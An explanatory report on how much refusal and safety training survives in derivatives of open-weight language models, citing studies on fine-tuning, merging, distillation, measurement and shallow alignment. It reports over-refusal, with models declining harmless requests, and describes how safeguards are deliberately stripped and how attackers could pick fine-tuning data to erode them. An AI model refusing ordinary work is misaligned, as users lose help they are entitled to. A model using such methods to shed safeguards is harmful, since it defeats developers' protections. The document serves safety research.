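# Do Models Built on Open-Weight AI Inherit Its Safety Training?

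## What is a derivative model, and what could it inherit?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to produce every answer. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known families of open-weight models. A derivative model is one made by modifying another model's weights or by training a model on another model's outputs. The organisation that made the earlier model is called the upstream developer.

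Derivatives are common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models, and drew family trees linking fine-tuned models to their parents. Many developers give their models safety training, which is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends, but they lose control over what happens to that training after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI products. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, which it serves from its own computers, after outside evaluation found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million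 times a month when the paper was written.

How much safety training a derivative keeps depends on what the next developer does to the weights and how far through training they were when the developer took them.

### How a model is built

A large language model generates text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), adding it, and predicting again. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to reduce its prediction errors on a very large collection of text. *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers (Türkoğlu, 2026), calls the result the base model. A base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may answer or continue with five more questions, since either is plausible text.

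In instruction tuning, developers train the base model further on instructions paired with example answers. This adjusts the model's weights so that it tends to give similar answers. Preference training usually follows. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. In the older method, a second model learns to predict those choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The result of these stages is an instruct model.

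Safety training uses the same two techniques with different data. To train by example, developers pair harmful requests with refusals, but they also have to include plenty of ordinary requests with ordinary answers. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, notes that without these its data would pair short task requests almost only with refusals, and a model could easily learn to associate the two. To train by preference, developers mark the refusal as the preferred answer and the unsafe reply as the rejected one. Some developers sample both replies from the model itself. Others use collections of human judgements such as PKU-SafeRLHF, which *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) describes as more than 30,000 expert comparisons, each with two responses to one prompt and separate judgements of helpfulness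 and harmlessness. Another variant trains the model to write out its reasoning before it decides whether to refuse or answer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares this variant with plain training by example and with training by preference, each applied to base models, using 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety data set.

These later stages can take much less computation than pretraining. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruct model, Türkoğlu cites 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a measure of total computation) for training on example answers and 60 for preference training. Together, that is less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain the underlying GPT-3. These figures date from 2022, leave out the cost of human labelling, and cover only one model. Many developers have since put more computation into the later stages.

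### Why the starting point matters

Refusal training normally comes after pretraining, so a developer who downloads a base model and does the instruction tuning in-house starts with weights that have had little or no refusal training. The derivative's tendency to refuse will come from that developer's training and from whatever the base model learned from its pretraining text.

Base models can refuse harmful requests even without chat training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) put 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. One possible explanation is that web text now contains transcripts of chatbots refusing requests. Another is that developers filter their pretraining text and add synthetic material. Neither fully explains LLaMA 1, whose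 web text predates ChatGPT and which still refused about half the requests, often in short, blunt statements.

A downstream developer could not rely on this behaviour, though. Kissane and colleagues warn that small edits to the prompt can greatly change a base model's answers. In the discussion under their post, a check on Pythia, a model with publicly documented training text, found that it refused 13% of requests. The rate rose to 100% when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, and many of those refusals were claims that it was unable to help.

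The line between base and instruct models has also become less sharp. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) uses Olmo 3, whose developers add synthetic reasoning text in a "mid-training" phase before instruction tuning. Other researchers put safety material into pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that its standard base model completed 44% of unsafe prompts and its safety-pretrained one 11%. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a fall from 9.89% to 2.92%, or to 1.01% in its strongest variant. The rates for the two standard models differ by a factor of more than four, so neither describes base models in general. When a developer has added safety material in pretraining, even a base model has safety training that derivative models could inherit.

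Conversely, the label "instruct" doesn't guarantee that a model has had safety training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "base" and "instruct" as shorthand for a model's safety status before someone modifies it, but some instruct models have learned to follow instructions and little else. According to *TuCo* (2025), the tuning data for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma included safety data, while Mistral and Vicuna were tuned only for instruction following. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that version 0.3 of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter instruct model complied with roughly 70% of a benchmark of harmful requests. A derivative of that model would have little refusal behavior to inherit.

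A new developer can do its own safety training. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for European Portuguese that was tuned on example answers and then on 478,000 preference pairs. The pairs included existing safety collections and a new one fitted to Portuguese culture.

### The ways to derive a model

There are five common routes, and the main difference between them is whether the original weights survive in some form.

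| Route | What the developer does | What happens to the original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data | Kept and adjusted; with an adapter, left as they were beneath a small added set |
| Continued pretraining | Resumes next-token prediction on new text, often in another language | Kept and adjusted, often substantially |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models | Blended |
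| Compression | Stores the weights less precisely (quantization) or deletes some of them (pruning) | Kept in coarser or thinner form |
| Distillation | Trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs | The teacher's weights do not carry over |

Fine-tuning ranges from a company teaching a model its house style to someone deliberately training a model not to refuse requests. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

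Continued pretraining suits a developer whose language makes up little of the original training text. The model usually needs a fresh round of instruction tuning afterwards, and the choice of text can affect much more than its command of the language. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) took a small model already trained on about 50 billion tokens and trained two copies on 500 million more, using web text for one and safety-related text for the other. Both copies then went through identical later training. The copy trained on safety text lost less of its refusal behaviour, although the added text was only about 1% of the amount the model had already been trained on.

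Merging needs no training run, and some users do it on consumer hardware. *Model Merging* (2026) estimates that roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models were merges at the time of writing. A merge has several parent models, whose safety training may differ.

Compression is meant only to make a model cheaper to run, but it may still weaken safety in some models. *SafeStart* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that quantization, one form of compression, seems to have a close to neutral effect on safety for most models. It also cites losses of safety from compressing mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into many specialised parts and use only a few of them for each token.

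Definitions of a derivative model differ on whether distillation counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it takes another model's weights. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation lists four relations between a model and its parent (fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version), but not distillation. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the Gemma generations before Gemma 4, a model is a derivative if someone trains it on synthetic data from Gemma to make it perform similarly, though the outputs themselves are not derivatives. This broader definition fits the question of inheritance better, since a model can pick up habits from another model's answers as well as from its weights. It is also much harder to apply, because a family tree based on Hugging Face's four relations has no place for a model trained only on another model's answers.

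A model can have both kinds of descent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B started from the weights of Meta's Llama and was trained on data from DeepSeek's R1, so it has two upstream developers with different ideas of what a model should refuse. Hugging Face's "base_model" field can also mislead, because it names the parent even when the parent isn't a base model. The example in its documentation is Zephyr 7B beta, a chat model.

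### Four things that may pass on

Refusals are the easiest part of safety training to observe, because a model either declines a request or does not. Much of the research on derivatives understandably measures little else, but this leaves out a good deal of safety training.

Broader dispositions include honesty, staying within limits that a user or developer has set, and not working against the person giving instructions. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes the usual target of safety training as a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Some developers also make "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, so that evaluators can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. A test of refusals would not show whether a model is honest, because a helpful-only model may still be honest, and a model that declines every question about weapons could still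 misreport the results of a task it had failed.

A model can pick up political views and other value judgments at several stages. According to Türkoğlu, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues argue that patterns of web participation, data collection and filtering favour views that are already dominant. Human feedback adds the outlook of the people who give it, who for InstructGPT were about 40 mostly English-speaking labellers. A derivative may inherit the upstream developer's account of a disputed border or historical event along with the original model's language ability. Whether that is a defect depends on who is judging, and a downstream developer may want to keep the model's refusals but replace its political views, or the reverse.

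Dangerous knowledge is information that refusals are meant to withhold, for example about pathogens or cyberattacks. Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that it is hard to remove afterwards. A refusal keeps the knowledge out of an answer but leaves it in the weights. A developer who starts from a base model therefore gets nearly all of the knowledge and very little of the tendency to refuse. In distillation, the student model gets only what is in the teacher's outputs, in addition to what it learned in its own pretraining.

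### How researchers measure what is left

The usual measure is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The safety gap is the difference in a model's behavior before and after someone removes its safeguards.

In an invented example, testers send a model 400 harmful requests and it answers 12, so its harmful-compliance rate is 12/400, or 3%. After modification, it answers 292 of the same requests, or 73%. Measured by compliance alone, the safety gap is 70 percentage points.

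A model with no dangerous knowledge could also show a gap of that size. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies the compliance rate by the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. It calls this product "effective dangerous capabilities" and defines the safety gap as the change in it. If the invented model scores 60% on such questions both before and after modification, the product rises from about 2% (0.6 × 0.03) to about 44% (0.6 × 0.73), a gap of 42 points. At 40% accuracy, the gap would be 28 points. A model with no relevant knowledge can still show a gap because it can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, but the method does separate capable models from those that merely comply.

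Refusals are not straightforward to count. The simplest method searches each reply for stock phrases of apology or refusal. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) searches the first 400 characters of each reply this way, and notes that this measures refusal behaviour, not whether the content is safe. Kissane and colleagues expected their phrase counter to miss some refusals, especially from base models, which phrase them less predictably. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found such phrases less reliable for reasoning models, which write out their deliberation before they answer, so a refusal may come late or in unusual words. A phrase search can also count a reply as cooperative because it contains no apology, even if it says nothing useful.

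Many researchers now use a second language model as the judge. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax*, for example, uses a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on human judgements of whether a reply counts as a refusal. This kind of judge takes a reply's meaning into account, but it makes mistakes of its own, and they do not cancel out when rates before and after modification are compared. Suppose that the judge recognises every harmful answer from the invented model but also mistakes 5% of refusals for answers. Before modification there are 388 refusals, so about 19 false alarms join the 12 real answers and the measured rate is nearly 8% instead of 3%. After modification there are only 108 refusals, and the rate rises from 73% to just over 74%. The measured gap is therefore about 66 points instead of 70. Comparisons between studies that use different judges deserve some caution for this reason,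 especially where the rates are low.

A low harmful-compliance rate can also result from over-refusal, the habit of declining harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has a rate of zero but is useless. In milder cases, *Beyond Safe Data* reports that SafeLM, another model, declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate, and would not help with a diaper advertisement because the product was for children. Careful studies therefore report separate refusal rates for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts that look risky. Test sets can also include harmless requests among the harmful ones. If 40 of the 400 invented requests only sounded harmful, and the original model refused all 40 while the modified one answered them, then 40 of the 280 additional answers counted in the gap did no damage. A derivative that answers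 more borderline questions than its parent may have lost some safety training or only some excess caution, and telling the two apart requires reading the answers.

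## How much safety behaviour survives ordinary fine-tuning?

An instruct model fine-tuned on harmless data usually keeps some of its safety training, but how much varies widely, and developers have to test the result to find out. In controlled experiments, Llama models that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with about 8% to 45% of them after such fine-tuning. Some published derivatives refuse more harmful requests than their parent models did, though several of these also refuse far more harmless ones.

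### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training, and much later work starts from this result. They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, popular datasets of everyday instructions with example answers. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosts but lets customers fine-tune, and the other was Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They also fine-tuned the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset for teaching text models to discuss images once they are connected to a vision component.

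Each run made one pass (epoch) through the data, and the Llama runs used the officially recommended settings. The researchers gave each model harmful requests from 11 categories before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
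| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The same model's starting rate differs slightly between data sets because the researchers tested it with each data set's own standard opening instructions. Safety fell in every case. Llama still gave no fully harmful answer to about five requests in six, so most of its refusal behaviour survived one pass through harmless data. The rate leaves out partly harmful replies, which score below 5.

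The damage was generally greater when the researchers departed from the recommended settings so that each update changed the weights more. With all the data sets, both models complied more readily with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety data may have included little on these subjects, or that the pretraining text may explain the pattern. A developer who checks only the average could miss a serious loss of safety in one category.

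### Newer models, longer training

Both of those models date from 2023, and developers have changed their safety training since. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, ran a similar test on three later instruct models. They used harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had published, with a different automatic judge. One training set contained school maths problems and the other paired plain-language questions with database queries. These are the harmful-compliance rates after ordinary fine-tuning with no protective measures:

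| Model | Data | Before | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Maths | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Maths | 23.6% | 29.4% | 34.5% | 42.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Code | 23.6% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Maths | 12.1% | 14.5% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
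| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code | 12.1% | 27.0% | 39.4% | 52.8% |

Compliance with harmful requests rose at every step. Qi and colleagues had found that extra epochs on Alpaca did not always make the model less safe, perhaps because an over-trained model also answers harmful questions badly. The newer figures are less reassuring. Stopping early might limit the damage, but Zhang and colleagues found that longer training generally improved performance on the developer's intended task.

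Fine-tuning on code looks much more dangerous than fine-tuning on maths in these results, but one epoch of code probably involved about ten times as much training. The paper lists 77,577 training examples for code and 7,473 for maths.

After fine-tuning on code, Llama's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by about as many percentage points as the other two models' rates, but it started much lower and remained the lowest. In this experiment a safer parent model produced a safer derivative, though the derivative was still hardly safe, since it answered 45% of harmful requests.

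Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, compared parent models and training methods on a larger scale. They fine-tuned four instruct models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to produce 235 variants from two popular sets of conversations and another 96 from a coding set. All their methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition. Adapter methods change the calculations inside the model, whereas prompt-based methods learn a short string of artificial tokens and place it before every input. Adapters were generally safer. Prompt-based methods reduced safety more often, even though they train very few new parameters, so the size of the change to a model is a poor guide to how much safety it loses.

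The riskier methods are rare. Of the 49,982 adapter settings files that Taraghi and colleagues collected from Hugging Face, 48,007 were for LoRA.

Of the four parent models, Llama 3 stayed comparatively stable after fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 became modestly safer, Gemma declined most steeply and Mistral varied most. Meta describes two stages of safety training for Llama 3, while Google's report on that Gemma version describes no specific safety fine-tuning and Mistral's documentation mentions none. That fits the idea that more thorough safety training lasts longer, but four models are too few to establish it. Qwen's gain also depended on the fine-tuning, since the same model became much less safe when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on maths and code.

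Taraghi and colleagues found no significant safety difference between matched chat and coding runs. This makes it more likely that the gap between maths and code in Zhang and colleagues' table reflects the amount of training. Like Qi and colleagues, they found that averages hide damage in particular categories. In their runs, this was especially true of child abuse and adult content.

The measured safety of a fine-tuned model also depends partly on chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which covers 150 fine-tuned versions of two models, reports that safety results can change when researchers repeat the same training with a different random seed. The seed affects details such as the order of the training examples. The amount of randomness in the model's answers also affected the results, often substantially. A developer who trains and tests a model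 once therefore sees only one of a range of possible results.

### Derivatives that people have published

Researchers made all of these derivatives themselves, but *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested models that other people had released on Hugging Face. Its main purpose was to try out a patch for restoring the models' lost safety, which meant first measuring how much they had lost.

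Han and Takahashi began with text models of roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters released since September 2024, and ranked them by their number of derivatives on 7 January 2026. The top four were Llama-3.2-1B, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They found 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of these four, and kept the 1,298 whose descriptions contained terms related to fine-tuning or safety. A language model then checked whether each description stated the task, the training method, the data set and any safety measures. It found that 1,067 named the task but only 147 mentioned safety.

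The researchers then hand-picked a varied set of the better-documented Llama and Qwen models, which gave them 12 to compare with two instruct parents. They repeated the process for two larger parents, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, with four derivatives each. One of the 20 models was the base version of Llama-3.2-1B. Six others came from people who had set out to remove refusals or had trained on harmful data, so they are not evidence of accidental loss of safety behaviour. The other 13 had ordinary purposes, with the partial exception of ReAligned, whose makers wanted different political behaviour and fewer refusals.

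Each model received prompts from 15 public test sets, which contain 12,538 prompts in total. Three language models judged the replies by majority vote. The table shows the change in each ordinary derivative's scores, in points out of 100, from those of its instruct parent. A minus sign means worse behaviour, which is more compliance in the first two score columns and more needless refusals in the last.

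| Parent | Derivative and purpose | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | APIGen-FC, using software tools | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Instruct-v2-FC, using software tools | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CyberXP, assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Vikhr, general instructions | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
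| Llama-3.2-1B | code-instruct, programming | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Aegis-SFT-DPO, conversation | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Sushi-Coder, programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DynaGuard, checking content | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-FC, using software tools | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LeetCoder, programming | −13.3 | −14.9 | +9.2 |
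| Llama-3.1-8B | Nemotron Safety Guard, checking content | +11.9 | +10.0 | −9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | CodeForged, programming | −4.1 | +2.9 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | ReAligned, political re-alignment | +1.6 | +1.4 | +0.8 |

Eight of the 13 models did worse on harmful requests, and the other five held steady or improved. All four programming models did worse, two of them by more than 13 points.

Han and Takahashi report an average loss of 4.9 points on harmful requests for the Llama-3.2-1B group. This figure probably overstates the effect of fine-tuning, because the group includes the base model, which scored 17.5 points below the instruct version. Two other members, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, seem to have started from that same base model. In the layer the researchers measured, the weights of the base model and these two all differ from the instruct model's by the same 18.3%, while the other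 five differ by less than 4%. If so, these two never had Meta's instruction-stage safety training. Without the three models, the average loss falls to about 0.9 points.

The safety gains need the same caution. Qwen3-1.7B-FC improved by 18.5 points on harmful requests but lost almost 30 on harmless ones, so much of its apparent safety may come from refusing more often in general. DynaGuard and Nemotron Safety Guard also refused more harmless requests. Only Vikhr and ReAligned became safer without a large increase in over-refusal, and ReAligned's change is too small to mean much.

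Small differences mean little here, because the judges often disagreed. All three gave the same verdict on only 22.4% of 275,966 replies from patched versions of the models. Han and Takahashi show some of the resulting errors. A majority of the judges counted a reply from Vikhr as harmful although it opened with an apology and a refusal. A reply from CodeForged that was mostly a string of punctuation marks also counted as a successful attack. DynaGuard is designed to classify whether content breaks a rule, and when it labelled a harmful request a violation, the judges recorded compliance. Han and Takahashi treat the exact point differences as indications of direction.

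Two features of the tests also limit what the table can show. The parent models scored between 55 and 65 out of 100 on harmful requests, so they were not especially safe to begin with. Every model also received the same opening instructions, which told it to refuse unsafe requests, so a derivative deployed without them might behave worse.

Han and Takahashi also chose well-documented models and wanted variety rather than a random sample, so the averages do not estimate how much safety a typical Hugging Face derivative loses. The survey shows that a developer can't rely on a model's description to judge its safety. The Aegis model scored almost as badly as a base model even though its description mentions content safety, while Vikhr improved even though its description has no safety note.

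### What predicts the loss

One proposed predictor of how much safety behaviour survives is the similarity between a developer's fine-tuning data and the upstream developer's safety-training data. Upstream developers rarely publish their safety-training data, so Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) created their own for *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They trained the Llama 2 base model on 52,000 ordinary conversations and up to 7,774 harmful prompts, each paired with the response that Meta's own chat model gives to it.

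Before each experiment, the researchers ranked the safety examples by similarity to the planned fine-tuning data, using a language model's internal representations of each text. Some models received the most similar examples, some the least similar, and some a random selection. They then fine-tuned all the models on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a collection of about 16,000 chat conversations with summaries.

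With 5,000 safety examples, the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 44.7% for the models given the most similar examples, 41.3% for the random selection and 39.7% for the least similar. After SAMSum, the rates were 39.0%, 36.7% and 35.7%. Similarity had the predicted effect, but it was modest. On Alpaca, the gap between most and least similar widened from 5 points to 10.33 when the researchers also mixed some safety examples into the fine-tuning data. With only 1,000 safety examples, the pattern was less regular, and the random selection had the highest rate on Alpaca, at 56.3%.

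The amount of safety data made a bigger difference than its similarity to the fine-tuning data. A model trained on all 7,774 safety examples had a harmfulness rate of 3.3% before fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset and 32.3% after. A model trained on no safety examples went from 63.3% to 55.3%. Fine-tuning thus shrank the gap between the two models from 60 percentage points to 23.

Hsiung and colleagues recommend that upstream developers keep their safety data confidential, since an attacker could use it to choose fine-tuning data that damages the model's safety training. But downstream developers could not then check whether their own data is similar to the safety data. Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service are better placed to make this comparison because they hold both sets of data.

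Some harmless examples also damage safety more than others. Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca into groups of similar questions and found that 100 harmless examples sharing one format did more damage than 100 chosen for their resemblance to harmful material. This matters for ordinary developers, whose data may well be repetitive because they want a model to do one thing.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, give every training example a risk score. They train two reference versions of a model, one towards safe answers and one towards unsafe answers, then calculate how a single training step on an example would move the weights. The score is higher when the step points more towards the unsafe version than the safe one. They report that the scores remain useful across different models and training methods. A filter for toxic language would miss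 high-scoring examples that contain nothing toxic. However, building two reference models is probably too much work for a small developer.

Their experiments also suggest that safety tests run partway through fine-tuning can mislead developers. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples, a safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0 while the weights were changing fastest, then dropped below 1.0 after the changes had slowed.

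### Training for reasoning

Developers often make a reasoning model from an instruct model by training it on worked solutions or by rewarding good results with reinforcement learning. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with the instruct models they were made from. The researchers judged only the final answers, and measured several kinds of behaviour that a simple refusal test would miss.

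Training on worked solutions did the most consistent damage. The average toxicity score of the models' text rose from 17.7% to 41.9% under neutral instructions. When the instructions prohibited toxic content, the score still rose from 13.5% to 40.9%. Reinforcement learning raised the scores less, to 31.4% and 20.9% respectively, but caused the largest increase in stereotyped answers.

The models trained on worked solutions also became worse at deciding when to refuse. On short questions about whether an action was wrong, which a model ought to answer, their refusals rose from 0.5% to 82.7% and their accuracy fell from 59.1% to 25.7%. They also refused 73.6% of questions about events in 2023, which should have been within their knowledge.

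The results for privacy depended on the prompt. When the conversation included examples of someone refusing to reveal personal details, the instruct models leaked such details in about 22% of cases, and the reasoning models, which were trained on worked solutions, leaked them in 83%. When the examples encouraged disclosure, the reasoning models leaked details slightly less often than the instruct models, at 88% against 97%.

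These figures are averages over several models, and different kinds of reasoning training may have different effects. The paper's most striking fall in refusals of harmful requests was in distilled models. Han and Takahashi's survey adds a little evidence on refusals from two other derivatives, DynaGuard and Qwen3-1.7B-FC. Both went through reinforcement learning, and both kept or improved their safety scores while refusing many more harmless requests. But their developers trained both for specialised jobs, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause.

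Kini and colleagues also measured how far each reasoning model's likely outputs on sensitive prompts had shifted from its parent's. Larger shifts often went with larger losses of safety, so this measure could serve as a warning sign. Han and Takahashi instead measured how closely each derivative's internal refusal signal matched its parent's, and found only a weak relation with the overall decline in safety.

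Developers who download a reasoning model often get little help from its documentation. According to Kini and colleagues, the technical reports for Qwen3, DeepScaleR and s1 include no evaluations of safety or of the five related qualities the researchers examined. The reports for Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek's distilled models cover only safety.

### Adapting a model to another language

Developers can adapt a model to Russian or Persian by fine-tuning an instruct model on examples in the new language or by continuing its pretraining. Continued pretraining usually changes the weights more, and the experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently* suggests that the choice of text affects how much refusal behaviour survives it.

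Vikhr is a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, fine-tuned by a project that adapts open models to Russian, using its own set of instructions. In Han and Takahashi's tests, it did better than its parent by 6.2 points on harmful requests and 11.6 on cyber misuse, with almost no change in over-refusal. This is evidence that English-language safety behaviour can survive fine-tuning in Russian, though it comes from one very small model. The main test sets are in English, so the result doesn't show whether Vikhr would refuse the same requests in Russian.

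Evidence about safety training in Chinese models has a similar gap. The Qwen derivatives show a mix of lost safety, improved safety and over-refusal, but they were tested in English, and their makers were not trying to teach them a new language. None of the experiments above covers Persian. Han and Takahashi cite earlier work showing that narrow fine-tuning can make safety fail in multilingual models, so safe behaviour in one language is weak evidence of safe behaviour in another.

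A fair test would put the same harmful and harmless requests to the parent and the derivative in both languages, with fluent speakers checking a sample of the judgements. It would also have to measure ability in the new language, because better language skills can raise measured compliance even if the tendency to refuse has not changed. For example, a parent that knows little Persian might answer harmful requests in that language with nonsense, while the derivative answers them fluently and harmfully. The derivative would be more dangerous in Persian, but preserving the parent's refusals more carefully would not be enough to fix the problem.

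## Why is safety training so easily lost?

Fine-tuning weakens refusals because the usual training objective rewards a model only for its performance on the new data. This explains why refusals can fade, but not why they fade so much faster than a model's other abilities. Researchers have proposed several reasons. Refusals may depend on the first few words of an answer, on a small share of the weights, or on a single internal signal. Safety training is also tiny compared with pretraining, and updates for a new task may counteract the updates that taught the model to refuse. These explanations overlap, and none accounts for all the results. The evidence best fits the idea that a fine-tuned model still detects that a request is harmful, but this no longer triggers a refusal.

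### What fine-tuning optimises

A developer who fine-tunes a model supplies a data set D of pairs, each consisting of a request x and the answer y that the model should give. Training then searches for weights θ that make the following loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = average over D of −log p(y | x; θ)

Here p(y | x; θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives the answer y to the request x. If the model gives the desired answer a probability of 0.5, the loss on that example is about 0.69. Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts the loss to about 0.11. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the average loss.

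The loss includes harmful requests only if the developer puts some into D. Suppose that D contains only maths problems, and that two versions of a model solve them equally well, but one refuses every request for help with fraud and the other refuses none. Their losses are identical, so the objective does not favour the version that refuses. But a training step that improves the model's maths also changes how it responds to requests about fraud, because the same weights process both.

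A developer who wants to keep the refusals has to add a term for them:

L(θ) = α × (loss on safety examples) + (1 − α) × (loss on task examples)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the safety examples count. Zhang and colleagues, whose maths and code experiments appear in the previous section, found that the best α depends on the task, and that the ranges that worked for different tasks sometimes barely overlapped. The extra term slowed the loss of safety but did not stop it. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on code, Llama's harmful-compliance rate was 25.0% to 38.5% with four published methods that add safety examples to the objective, compared with 45.0% without them.

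The basic fine-tuning objective gives a model's general knowledge no more protection than its refusals, but the knowledge survives much better. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on 256 examples, and it then complied with none of their harmful test requests. After they fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, it complied with 85.7% of the harmful requests. They also trained a second copy on science questions. After the same fine-tuning, its accuracy on those questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%.

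The training in this experiment was harsh enough that the first model's score on a broad knowledge test also fell, from 66.5% to 52.5%, which a developer would probably notice. With a LoRA adapter, the method most people use, the same 100 examples raised harmful compliance to only 24.5%, although 5,000 examples raised it to 58.8%. Safety still fell more than other abilities did, and that difference needs explaining.

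### The first few words

Safety training may change little beyond the opening of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. When they gave two chat models 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma with "I am unable" 96.7%.

These openings matter because a model without safety training can finish a refusal once it is given the opening. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its replies begin with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A model learns in pretraining that text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one.

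Safety training can suppress a harmful answer by making only its first word unlikely. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of its first word multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first word. In a hypothetical case, the first word has a probability of 0.5 and the rest 0.9, so the harmful answer has a probability of 0.45. If training cuts the first word's probability to 0.0001 and leaves the rest at 0.9, the harmful answer almost disappears. But the model would still complete it nine times in ten if it got past the first word.

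The usual methods do little to teach the model more than this. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, rather than breaking off halfway through a harmful answer. In preference training, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely begins a harmful answer, so there is almost nothing to penalise later in the answer.

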